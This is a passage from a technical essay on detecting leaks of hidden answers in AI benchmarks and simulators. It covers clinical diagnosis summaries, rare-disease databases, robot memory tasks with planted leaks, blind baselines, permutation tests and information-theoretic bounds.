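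Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score but barely changed the gaps, which went from 14.2 and 19.8 points to 14.8 and 20.3. Other words still revealed the diagnosis, such as "melena", the medical term for black, tarry stools, which points to bleeding in the gut. Zhu, Li and Mao illustrate the problem with an invented patient. The arrival record describes a weak 68-year-old woman with a fast pulse, and a summary written later mentions two days of black stools and daily ibuprofen. The summary never names the bleeding, so a filter for diagnosis names would accept it.

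Such filters are still in use. In *VeriDx* (2026), a model checks whether the patient's presentation directly states the final diagnosis, and the system deletes the phrase if it does.

The style of the summaries explains little of the gap. When the same model rewrote the reconstruction as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. The registered replication used 1,091 other patients from the same cohort and found gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points. A differently worded prompt, however, shrank one model's gaps to 10.0 and 7.1 points.

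All these gaps are upper bounds on the effect of hindsight. A doctor could have asked the woman about her stools on arrival, in which case her answer belongs to E. But MIMIC-IV doesn't include the notes emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the reconstruction lacks whatever patients told them. The 14.2-point gap therefore includes both legitimate history and details that an author selected because the diagnosis was known, and these data can't separate the two.

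The inflated scores barely changed the ranking of agents. Six agents read the same descriptions and could order up to eight examinations and see the real results. Their average accuracy was 30.7% from the reconstruction, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. Between the reconstruction and the summary, only one of the 15 pairs of agents changed places, which gives a Kendall's tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. These agents ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that agents of similar strength would keep their order. They might change places, as KBRD and BARCOR did.

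### Two errors in the audit

Zhu, Li and Mao also report two mistakes that other auditors could easily make. One was to mask the names of diagnoses by replacing each with a placeholder. A text classifier then identified 52.5% of diagnoses from the summaries, compared with 49.1% when the names were left in. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often and where the summary's author had named the disease, which differs between diseases. When the names were deleted instead, the classifier identified 49.5%.

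The other mistake made the registered test of summaries fail. The test compared the average probability that a summary classifier and a chief-complaint classifier each gave to the true diagnosis. The averages were almost the same, at 0.192 and 0.190, but the summary classifier was right in 49.1% of cases and the complaint classifier in 35.7%.

The summary classifier was underconfident. It gave its top diagnosis an average probability of 25%, although that diagnosis was right about half of the time. Rescaling both sets of probabilities to fit a separate group of patients changed the averages to 0.352 and 0.221, which revealed the difference. Zhu, Li and Mao kept the failed verdict, and recommend comparing classifiers by accuracy or by a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

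### Rare diseases and their published cases

Rare diseases make hindsight harder to avoid because there are so few patients. Zhu, Li and Mao cite an audit of this field by Yang and colleagues (2026), which found that language models infer the diagnosis from treatments mentioned in case descriptions. Doctors often choose a treatment because of the diagnosis, so mentioning the treatment can reveal the diagnosis.

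The reference data can also contain the answer. Diagnostic programs often compare a patient's symptoms with a database that lists the symptoms of each disease. Curators compile those lists partly from published case reports, and researchers then test the programs on patients from the same reports. A program may therefore match a patient with a list based partly on that patient. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that 60.6% of its test cases with ultra-rare diseases came from a publication that was also a source for the correct disease's list.

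The right disease ranked first in 49.4% of ultra-rare cases, but in only 25.6% after removing what came from the patient's own publication. The share fell to 5.2% after removing every symptom that the publication supported, even if other sources listed it too. This second test probably removes too much, because it also deletes typical symptoms that many patients share. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) likewise reports a sharp fall after removing such clues, with the patient and the database release unchanged. Removing evidence for competing diseases did not have the same effect. This problem is closer to contamination than to a leak in a generator, since the agent's reference book includes the solved case.

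### Keeping the answer from the writer

The most direct protection is to keep Z from whoever writes the text. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can infer a user's preferences from past conversations and records of orders and searches. That evidence exists before a new task starts, so in a test of this kind the designer can keep the preferences from the model that plays the user. This doesn't work for a simulated laboratory, because its results have to depend on the disease. The past conversations can also leak the preferences if their author knew them.

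*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) includes questions about whether an employee could have known something on a given date, based on the documents that person had access to. The language model that writes these questions receives the employee, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing, but never the correct answer. The program then rejects questions that contain the answer, a document's identifier or a phrase that hints at the answer. If the model keeps failing this check, the program uses a fixed neutral template instead.

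Withholding the answer keeps it from leaking through the wording of a question, but it can still leak through the choice of questions. If the right answer for one employee were nearly always "no", the employee's name would be enough to guess it, however neutral the wording. Flynt therefore limits the number of questions per employee and per type of event, balances the possible answers and shuffles the finished set.

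*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic as a kind of blind baseline while the benchmark is being built. The benchmark has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts, such as a preference for blunt feedback. An agent helps each user with a series of tasks, and the researchers then check how many of the facts they can reconstruct from the agent's stored memory. Each task should give the user a natural reason to reveal a fact without itself stating the fact. The critic sees only the task statement and rejects or rewrites any task from which it can recover the fact.

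Such a critic can make the designer overcorrect and write tasks that never bring the fact up. To check for this when a reconstruction fails, Ma and colleagues first give a model the task and the hidden fact and have it judge whether the task could plausibly have drawn the fact out. They also look for the fact in the conversation. They attribute the failure to the memory system only if the user revealed enough.

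Somebody still has to read the finished files. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an AI agent write whole benchmarks, including some about whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticism. The model behind the agent also reviewed the benchmarks and found a leak in one supposedly neutral evidence file, which said that a table lacked the requested comparisons and so revealed that the reply was incomplete. The solvers' near-perfect scores could not have exposed this, because an easy benchmark with no leak would have produced the same scores.

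## A robot memory benchmark with accidental and planted leaks

In a physics simulation, a leak can be a difference of a few millimeters in an object's position, which nobody would notice by reading the files. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found and repaired three accidental leaks in their own robot tasks. They then planted a fourth leak, of known size, to see whether their checks would catch it.

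The main task uses a simulated robot arm. At the start of an episode, the arm sees a cue that determines which of two sides it should grasp an object from and which of two slots it should place the object in. The cue then disappears. The arm waits, grasps the object, waits again while holding it, and places it. In the shortest version, the grasp comes three steps after the cue and the placement comes nineteen steps after the cue.

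During both waits, the correct behavior doesn't depend on the cue, so nothing the arm sees should indicate the slot. An arm that later picks the right slot must therefore have remembered it. The arm needs two bits of memory before the grasp (one for the side and one for the slot), one between the grasp and the placement, and none afterward.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that such a task is "memory improvable", meaning that agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less. Agents are supposed to close that gap by using memory, but a leak would also let them close it.

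The cue reveals the slot completely, so if E covers the whole episode, no side channel can satisfy I(Z; C | E) > 0. A side channel can only spare the arm from having to remember the slot, much as the numbering of the bipartite graphs spared a model from having to work out the groups. In a memory test, E therefore has to mean what the designer intends the arm to see at the current step, and anything else visible at that step that reveals the slot is a leak.

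The policy, the program that controls the arm, learns by imitating recordings of a scripted expert. Li and colleagues gave it an unusually simple memory that stores one of 16 codes at each step and carries nothing else forward. This lets them measure how many bits the memory holds and whether those bits identify the side and the slot. A training run passes their memory check if the code supplies more than 90% of the required information throughout both waits and at the first step of both the grasp and the placement.

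### Three accidental leaks

The smallest leak came from contact between the gripper and the object, which left traces of less than a millimeter in the sensor readings. Because the readings had no noise, a classifier could recover the object's hidden mass with 79% to 93% accuracy. To fix this, Li and colleagues added 2 mm of sensor noise and attached the object to the gripper without simulating contact. Noise alone would probably have been a weak fix, like the random delays in the pump test.

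In the main task, the mass doesn't affect what the arm should do, so knowing it wouldn't raise the success rate. But the researchers also wanted to measure whether policies store irrelevant details in memory, and a policy that can observe the mass doesn't need to store it.

The second leak was in a version of the task where the policy sees camera images. The simulator recorded the arm's position before each step but took the picture afterward. The picture for the placement decision therefore showed the arm already moving toward the correct slot.

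The memory measurements revealed the leak. In every training run, the policy predicted the first placement action without error, yet its memory held zero bits during the second wait. If the pictures had hidden the slot as intended, a policy with an empty memory would have been wrong about half the time. Li and colleagues then trained a classifier on single frames, and it identified the slot perfectly from placement frames but only at chance level from frames of the wait, so the leak was in the placement frames.

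They collected the images again with the right timing. The classifier's accuracy at the placement decision fell to 45%, below the 52% it would get by always naming the more common slot. The late picture had made the task look solved, but only 2 of 8 runs with the same basic training method now learned to remember the slot. The other six got it wrong 38% to 53% of the time.

The third leak occurred in a separate task where the mass does matter. The arm lifts an object of one of four masses, from 0.1 to 2.5 kg, and sags more under a heavier one. It puts the object back, waits for 6 or 20 steps, and must then grasp it from the side assigned to that mass. In the first recordings, a probe identified the mass from observations made during the wait with 88.5% accuracy (chance was 25%). The loaded arm had been setting objects down 1 to 11 mm too far forward and slightly rotated, so the object's resting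 position revealed the mass that the policy was supposed to remember.

Resetting the object's position in software didn't work, because the simulator had stored the old friction contacts and dragged the object back. The researchers instead added a fixture that holds the object at its starting position, 3 mm above the table, during the last step of the weighing phase. The probe then scored 25.0% and 24.4% for the two lengths of wait. It still scored 98% during the weighing, when the mass is supposed to be visible. Policies that can look back over the whole episode succeeded 82% and 84% of the time, so the task was still solvable.

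Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, guard against such traces more strictly. They bring a robot to the same situation through two different pasts, verify that all the robot's current inputs are identical, and exclude any pair that fails. In one task, a policy's memory changed its action in all 64 pairs, but the policy reliably chose the right tray in only 20. Their check also covers clocks, which matters because Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a robot policy that relied partly on elapsed time to judge how many repetitions it had completed.

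A policy can also store information in the position of its own arm. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the average hand positions for the two slots were 0.04 cm apart at the start of the transport and 2.07 cm apart by the end. Such a trace doesn't always help the policy, because in another run the positions differed by 5.7 cm and the policy still chose the slot no better than chance. The designer can't easily remove this channel, since a robot needs to sense where its arm is.

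### What the probes could recover

Li and colleagues also ran probes on the main task, for each phase and each hidden variable. The table gives the accuracy on 128 held-out episodes, with chance in parentheses:

| Phase | Grasp side (50%) | Slot (50%) | Full hidden value (3%) | Mass (25%) | Distractor (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 100% | 100% | 10% | 26% | – |
| First wait | 53% | 51% | 4% | 23% | – |
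| Grasp | 99% | 47% | 5% | 24% | – |
| Second wait | 51% | 46% | 3% | 18% | 99% |
| Placement | 49% | 100% | 4% | 26% | – |

The most important entries in the table are the slot's 51%, 47% and 46% in the phases between the cue and the placement. If the slot were visible in any of those phases, the arm wouldn't have to remember it all the way from the cue. With 128 episodes, the standard error at chance level is about 4.4 points, so the table is good evidence against a large leak but can't rule out one of a few points.

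The 99% for the grasp side during the grasp and the 100% for the slot during the placement are harmless, because once the arm has moved to one side, its position reveals the choice. Only the first step of each action tests memory, so the memory check uses that step.

The full hidden value is one of 32 possibilities and determines both the side and the slot. If each combination of side and slot corresponds to eight values, someone who knows only the combination can guess the full value 12.5% of the time. The 10% in the cue phase is therefore about what one would expect if the cue reveals only the combination.

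The probe's 99% for the distractor, which is irrelevant to the task, shows that it can read information from observations in the second wait. Its 46% for the slot in the same phase is therefore not simply the result of a broken probe.

### A leak of known size

For the planted leak, Li and colleagues shifted the observed height of the object in the gripper during the second wait, up for one slot and down for the other. The shift ranged from 0.5 to 8 mm, on top of the usual 2 mm of noise. The leak ends when the wait does, so the policy still has to remember the slot going into the placement phase, but it no longer has to remember the slot from the cue.

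They trained 16 policies at each level and tested each with the same leak in place. Below, a policy "places correctly" if it chooses the wrong slot in fewer than 5% of held-out recordings.

| Shift in height | None | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 59% | 52% | 61% | 83% | 84% | 96% |
| Right slot | 68% | 68% | 79% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Action error (mean squared) | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
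| Runs that place correctly | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Runs that pass the memory check | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

At 8 mm, every ordinary measure is better than on the clean task. The number of runs that place correctly rises from 5 to 16, while the number with the required memory falls from 5 to 3. A researcher who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the policies at 8 mm had the best memory, although they were the least likely to pass the memory check.

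Success dips at 0.5 mm and the action error is higher at 4 mm than at 2 mm, so the improvement isn't perfectly steady. At 1 mm, all seven runs that placed correctly also passed the memory check, so there is little sign that policies relied on a leak this small.

### Why the planned alarm failed

In the camera version, correct placements combined with an empty memory had revealed the leak. Li and colleagues made this combination a check for leaks before running the experiment. The check flags a run if the policy places correctly but its memory holds less than 0.9 bits during the second wait, when remembering the slot takes one bit. It flagged 1 of the 96 runs.

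The alarm measures only how much information the memory holds, regardless of what it is about. A policy that reads the slot from the object's height doesn't need to store the slot, but it can fill its memory with something else. At 2 mm, the policies that placed the object correctly held 1.0 to 2.7 bits in memory. In other experiments on this task, some of the surplus was about where the object had started, which helps predict the expert's exact movements.

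The alarm may have worked on the camera images because that leak was in the placement frame itself, so the policy didn't need to carry any information forward. Those runs also used twice the training penalty on stored information, which could also explain the result. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

After seeing the results, Li and colleagues tried rules based on the memory's contents. One flags a policy that places correctly but fails any part of the memory check. The other depends only on whether the memory held the slot during the second wait, ignoring the first wait and the grasp. To measure false alarms, they applied both rules unchanged to 1,432 earlier runs without a planted leak, 627 of which placed correctly. Of these, 166 came from policies trained without extra guidance about future behavior, as in the leak experiment.

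| Runs that place correctly | Fails any part of the check | Fails in the second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm leak | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| 4 mm leak | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| 8 mm leak | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Clean, no extra guidance | 9 of 166 | 0 of 166 |
| Clean, all training methods | 51 of 627 | 18 of 627 |

The broader rule gives more false alarms because a policy can remember the slot and forget the grasp side. Such a policy has a real memory failure, but it isn't using a leak to choose the slot.

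The narrower rule avoids most of these false alarms but misses most of the runs with the largest leak. At 8 mm, the height reveals the slot so clearly that the policy can copy it into memory during the second wait. The memory then contains the right information, and the rule can't distinguish information that came from the cue from information that came from the height.

Zero false alarms in 166 runs is a good result, but Li and colleagues still call both rules exploratory. They devised the rules after looking at the data they are supposed to explain, and nobody has yet tested the rules on a new leak. The 18 false alarms among all 627 runs also show that the false alarm rate depends on how the policy is trained.

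There is also a theoretical gap. A policy that reproduces the expert perfectly must have the slot in its memory or its observations, but the rules count a policy as placing correctly even if it errs up to 5% of the time. Suppose there is no leak and a policy's memory gives the wrong slot 4% of the time. About 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain, so the memory supplies only 76% of the required bit. The policy counts as placing correctly but falls below the 90% threshold, which sets off the alarm.

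### Checking the observations directly

Li and colleagues conclude that a direct probe of the observations is the proper check, and that an alarm based on memory is at most a reason to run one. A probe tests whether the slot is visible when it shouldn't be. The alarm also depends on whether a particular policy learned to use the leak and on what else it stored.

A rough calculation shows how well a probe should do on the planted leak. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 mm and nothing else affects the height, a single reading identifies the slot with these accuracies:

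| Shift in height | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from one reading | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Unlike the alarm, the probe gets better as the leak grows. With 128 test episodes, its 69% accuracy at a 1 mm leak would be more than four standard errors above chance. Averaging the six readings in the second wait would raise accuracy to 89% if the noise is independent at each step.

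A probe also takes little computing time. The simulator recorded 64 episodes in about 8 seconds, so recording 10,000 would take about 21 minutes and reduce the standard error to half a point. Each policy took 12 to 25 minutes to train, so all 96 took 19 to 40 hours of computing.

However, a probe can't show whether a policy used what was visible. At 1 mm it would correctly detect a leak, even though all seven policies that placed correctly had the slot in memory throughout both waits.

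## Testing whether side channels predict the hidden variable

The probes that exposed the leaks in the robot tasks belong to a more general audit, which a designer can run on any simulator before testing an agent:

1. Record everything that reaches the agent, and list each field that is not part of the intended evidence.
2. Run the generator many times. Use some episodes to train predictors of Z and keep the rest for scoring.
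3. Train one predictor on each side channel alone and another on all of them together.
4. Score the predictors on the episodes kept back.
5. Shuffle the values of Z among the episodes and repeat, to see which scores chance alone produces.
6. Repeat the comparison with the intended evidence among the inputs.

Episodes that share a plant layout or a template should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise a predictor can score well by recognizing the layout, and the designer will see a leak that would not appear with new layouts.

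### Listing the fields

A designer can more safely list possible side channels from a recording of what the agent received than from the generator's code, because error messages and folder listings are easy to overlook in code. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, scans the files the agent can open, the record of its model calls and the event log. The list should also include the order of items, the length of a text and the delay before a reply, although no field holds them.

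Searching the text for the answer is a quick first check. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compares styles of error message meant to help agents recover from mistakes. Its wordy messages were supposed to explain only what was wrong, but they contained the literal fix, so they worked about as well as structured ones. Removing the fix was expected to widen the gap between the two styles but didn't, and the task prompts turned out to give away answers too.

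A person needs to check the results of such searches. The deliberately oversensitive search in *AppSci-Bench* produced 348 hits in seven tasks, all of them false alarms. Such searches also need a comparison group. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examines tests in which an agent reads a bug report and has to find the file to change. The report named a correct file in 31.7% of the benchmark's items, but also in 28.6% of matched reports from outside the benchmark. People who report bugs often name the file, so most of the matches in the benchmark probably don't reflect a flaw in it. Both figures are minimums because the search found only exact matches.

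A text search would not find the leak in the pump identifiers, because the number 8 predicts the answer but isn't the answer itself. Detecting the leak requires a predictor.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

Blind baselines became well known in 2018 through natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common answer.

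Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. It could do this because workers took shortcuts when they were paid to write one hypothesis of each type for a premise. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "sleeping", or wrote about a cat, since many of the premises described photos of dogs. The instructions included an example that turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

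Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. On six of them, their blind model did better than always giving the most common answer. On one of those, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% from models that read both sentences. Even people who know what to look for can be wrong about which datasets leak. Poliak and colleagues expected their blind model to do especially well on another dataset, because its hypotheses repeat most of the premise, but it scored 49.95%, exactly the same as always giving the most common answer.

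Deleting the giveaway examples is a poor fix because it can create new giveaways. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it still helps predict the label.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis can also predict the label when a language model wrote the hypothesis. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some of the patterns that reveal the label. Having a second model rewrite the text therefore may not remove a leak.

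### Prompted and trained baselines

Many designers now run a blind test by prompting a language model with part of the input missing. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show what this test can miss. They study questions about images and videos, and give their blind model, Qwen2-7B, only the text. They split each test set into five parts, train the model on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score.

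| Multiple-choice questions | Blind model, prompted | Blind model, trained |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2% | 29.5% |

When a model is only prompted, the two benchmarks look equally free of learnable patterns. Training a model reveals that VSI-Bench does have such patterns, partly because its questions come from templates. For example, more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". The full procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

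The reverse happens on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, where training added almost nothing but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this score mostly to what the model learned in pretraining. A designer therefore needs both a trained probe to detect patterns in the generator and a prompted model to detect the use of background knowledge.

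A baseline with no model can expose a weak scoring rule. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) asks language models to predict how small Scratch programs change after a user's action. A baseline that copies the current state gets 91.4% of the fields right on one set of items, because most fields never change. It gets 0% under the main scoring rule, which counts only changed fields.

### Comparing a score with chance

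If a side channel carries no information about the worn pump, a probe should be right in about 12.5% of episodes. A permutation test shows how far from 12.5% it might stray by luck. The designer shuffles the worn bays among the episodes, which breaks any connection with the side channels and leaves everything else alone, then trains and scores the probe again. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

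*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes retraining the probe after each shuffle from a faster version that keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the test episodes. The faster version tests whether that probe beats chance, while retraining tests whether any probe of its type can learn to beat chance. Shuffling also gives the right comparison when some bays are worn more often than others and chance therefore isn't 12.5%.

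Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyze a similar test of whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. They label one set 0 and the other 1, mix them, train a classifier on part of the mixture and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy stays near 50%. Applied to requests about worn and healthy pumps, this test can detect a difference in delays, as the t-test does, but it can also use whole logs or images and detect differences that don't affect an average.

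The simplest p-value for such a test comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. Pumps from the same episode violate this assumption because exactly one of the eight is worn. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend a permutation test in such cases. The shuffle must then preserve the grouping into episodes, for example by moving the "worn" label only among the eight pumps of the same plant.

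### How many episodes an audit needs

Suppose an incomplete repair leaves the worn pump with the highest identifier in 17% of episodes. The number of test episodes that gives an audit an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is chance, 0.125, and p₁ is the probe's true accuracy, 0.17. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The result is 365 episodes. The original leak, with 56.25%, would need only seven.

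This assumes that the probe already has the right rule. If it has to learn the rule, it also needs training episodes, and a more flexible probe needs more of them. When the supply of data is fixed, this creates a trade-off between finding complicated patterns and keeping enough test cases to confirm them (Lopez-Paz and Oquab), but a simulator can usually generate more episodes.

Predicting the worn bay directly is much more efficient here than a two-sample test, which measures how well a classifier distinguishes real pairs of identifiers and worn bays from shuffled ones. At 17%, even the best classifier would be right only 52.25% of the time, and the two-sample test would need about 3,050 test pairs.

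Testing many fields raises the risk of false alarms. If a designer tests 20 clean and independent fields at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks like a leak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each field has to pass at 0.25%, which roughly doubles the number of episodes:

| Worn pump has the highest identifier in | Test episodes, one field | Test episodes, 20 fields |
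|---|---|---|
| 25% of episodes | 53 | 107 |
| 17% | 365 | 765 |
| 14% | 3,100 | 6,600 |

Holm's version of the correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When fields overlap, as identifiers and list positions often do, the designer can instead shuffle Z repeatedly, applying each shuffle to all fields and recording the best score any field reaches. The real scores are then compared with the distribution of these best scores.

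A strict correction for multiple comparisons isn't always wise in an audit, because a missed leak can invalidate the whole test, while a false alarm takes only an hour to check. New episodes are easy to generate, so a designer can use the loose 5% threshold and then retest any flagged channels on a fresh batch.

### What a side channel adds to the evidence

A probe given only C can produce both false positives and false negatives. It would flag the harmless log line that repeats which alarms sounded and miss the extra decimal places that mark wrong readings.

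The designer therefore has to compare a predictor that gets E with one that gets E and C. The best measure is log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the true answer. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) estimates leaked information as the log loss of a constant predictor, which uses only how common each secret is, minus the log loss of a trained classifier. Similarly, the log loss with E minus the log loss with E and C estimates I(Z; C | E). With the leaky identifiers, adding C lowers the log loss from 2.01 bits to 1.48 at best, which is the leak of 0.53 bits.

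This comparison can go wrong if the predictor with E is weak. Suppose it has to read the alarms from a picture of the control panel and often misreads them. The harmless log line would then improve its predictions and look like a leak. In a synthetic test, the designer can avoid this by using the ideal observer instead of a trained predictor. On average, no probe can beat the best possible use of E and C, so apart from sampling error the measured improvement can't exceed the true leak. Giving the probe the ideal observer's probabilities as an input also helps, because the probe then has to learn only what C adds.

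Log loss can detect a side channel that accuracy would miss, one that shifts the probabilities without changing the best guess. But log loss also depends on how well the probe is calibrated, which made the registered test of summaries in HindAudit misleading. The designer should therefore calibrate each probe on separate episodes before scoring it.

A second kind of shuffle shows whether a leak depends on a combination of fields. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, shuffle each input separately among examples with the same answer. This preserves each input's own relation to the answer but breaks the connections between inputs. If the designer does this to the extra decimals, a retrained probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 42.1%, which shows that the decimals help the probe only in combination with the readings. The designer can test I(Z; C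 | E) = 0 directly by shuffling the side channel among episodes with identical alarm patterns. Eight alarms give 256 patterns, so this takes thousands of episodes, and with richer evidence every episode may be unique.

### From accuracy to bits

An accuracy also puts a lower limit on the number of bits that leaked, through a result called Fano's inequality. If a probe is wrong with probability e, and Z has K equally likely values, then

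I(Z; C) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the probe is wrong. The last term allows for the uncertainty that remains when it is. For the leaky identifiers, e is 0.4375 and the limit is 0.78 bits, which equals the true leak because the other seven pumps are equally likely. Applied to the alarms, with their best accuracy of 42.1%, the same formula gives at least 0.39 bits, far below the true 0.99.

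Accuracy can also set an upper limit on the leak, but only if the predictor is the best possible one. If 56.25% were the best possible accuracy, the leak could be as large as 2.1 bits.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to limit how much a leak of known size can raise accuracy. A leak of one tenth of a bit can raise accuracy on the pump test from 12.5% to at most about 26%, so even a leak this small could double the score. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cautions that a limit of this kind applies to even the best classifier and doesn't predict what a real one will achieve.

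### Scores above the ceiling

The checks so far need no agent. Once an agent has taken the test, its score provides another check, because an agent that uses only the intended evidence can't beat the ideal observer except by luck. Suppose an agent names the worn pump in 60% of 200 episodes. At the ceiling of 42.1%, the standard error is √(0.421 × 0.579/200), or 3.5 points, so the agent's score is about five standard errors above the ceiling. Without a leak or some other error in the setup, the chance of a score this high is less than one in a million.

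A total score can hide a leak, as with the agent that names the highest identifier in 60% of episodes and scores only 38.75%. But the ceiling depends on how many alarms sounded:

| Alarms that sounded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 12.5% | 69.6% | 42.1% | 30.2% | 23.5% |

This agent ignores the alarms, so it scores 38.75% in every column. In episodes with three or more alarms, which make up 37% of the total, the average ceiling is only 27.6%. A test restricted to those episodes would catch the agent with 80% probability after about 285 episodes in all. The designer should choose the split before seeing the results, since trying many splits brings back the problem of multiple testing.

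A designer can compute the best achievable score when the probabilities of the evidence are known and the possible states are few enough to sum over, or when a formula exists. Tao and colleagues include both cases in POBAX, their suite of partially observable tasks. In a corridor task where the agent must remember a sign from the start, the best possible return is 4γⁿ⁺¹, where n is the corridor's length and γ is the per-step discount. For the board game Battleship, they use a program that tracks the probability of every ship position and uses those probabilities to choose its shots.

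If the agent decides what to observe, computing the ceiling also requires finding the best strategy for gathering evidence, which is often too hard. If a language model writes the evidence, nobody has the probabilities needed to compute the ceiling. Knowing the correct answers doesn't solve either problem. Lin and Zhang can get 100% by rerunning every Scratch program, but that is the ceiling for an agent that has the program. In the main condition, the models see only the current state and the action, and nobody has calculated the best possible score from that information. Showing the models the program raised their scores by 22.3 to 51.7 points.

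When the exact ceiling is unknown, reference models limited to legitimate inputs can give a rough idea of what score is normal. In one synthetic task in *LeakBench*, Bao and colleagues found that such models scored 0.25 to 0.33 on a measure of precision and recall, while models with leaked inputs scored about 0.45. An unexpected 0.45 would be a good reason to look for a leak, but a better model without leaked inputs might also reach it.

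### Agents with and without the full state

POBAX checks that its tasks are memory improvable by comparing agents that see different amounts of the state. In Battleship, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, another sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. An agent with memory should be able to match the second agent but usually can't match the third. Across the suite, Tao and colleagues found that three learning algorithms with memory did better than agents that saw only the current observation and worse than agents with more information, so the algorithms' gains probably came from memory.

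The gap shows that the hidden information is useful and that the current observation doesn't already supply all of it. If there is no gap, the information may be irrelevant, a leak may have revealed it, or the agents may have trouble learning for other reasons. In several simulated walking tasks, agents that had memory but saw only part of the state did better than agents that saw all of it but had no memory. Network size and the number of parallel simulations also changed the results considerably, so a comparison has to hold both fixed.

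A test can leak the hidden variable even if an agent that is told its value outscores one that has to infer it. With the leaky identifiers, an agent that is told the worn bay scores 100%, and one that uses the alarms and identifiers scores at most 63.2%. The gap is still 37 points, even though the leak has raised the lower score by 21 points. Comparing the two scores can reveal a complete leak, but it is a poor way to find a partial one.

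### When the probe finds nothing

A probe that scores at chance has failed to find a leak, but one may still exist. Brown and colleagues describe their score as a lower limit on what a stronger probe could exploit with the same access.

Gupta and colleagues measured how often good detectors miss leaks. They used response times from OpenSSL servers, some of which took longer to process incorrectly formatted messages. For delays of up to 25 microseconds, the better methods correctly classified about 54% to 69% of cases as leaking or not, compared with 50% for guessing. For longer delays and equal numbers of both message types, several reached 97% to 99%. The short delays were also real leaks, but they were small compared with the noise, and each dataset had at most a few thousand measurements.

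Training a probe on more data doesn't always reveal a leak. If the log includes the seed, a probe trained on a million episodes would almost certainly score 12.5%, because seeds that differ by one produce unrelated plants. An agent that can rerun the generator, however, would score 100%. The audit therefore has to consider what the agent can do with a field as well as whether a classifier can learn from it, and the seed should be hidden from the agent whatever the probe's score.

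Planting a leak of known size, like the shifted heights in the robot task, shows whether a probe can detect that kind of pattern. When an audit finds no leak, the designer can then also report how small a leak it could have detected. For example, with 10,000 test episodes, an audit of the pump identifiers has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in probe accuracy from 12.5% to 13.3%, provided the probe can learn the pattern.

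## Paired runs and generators that keep hidden state apart

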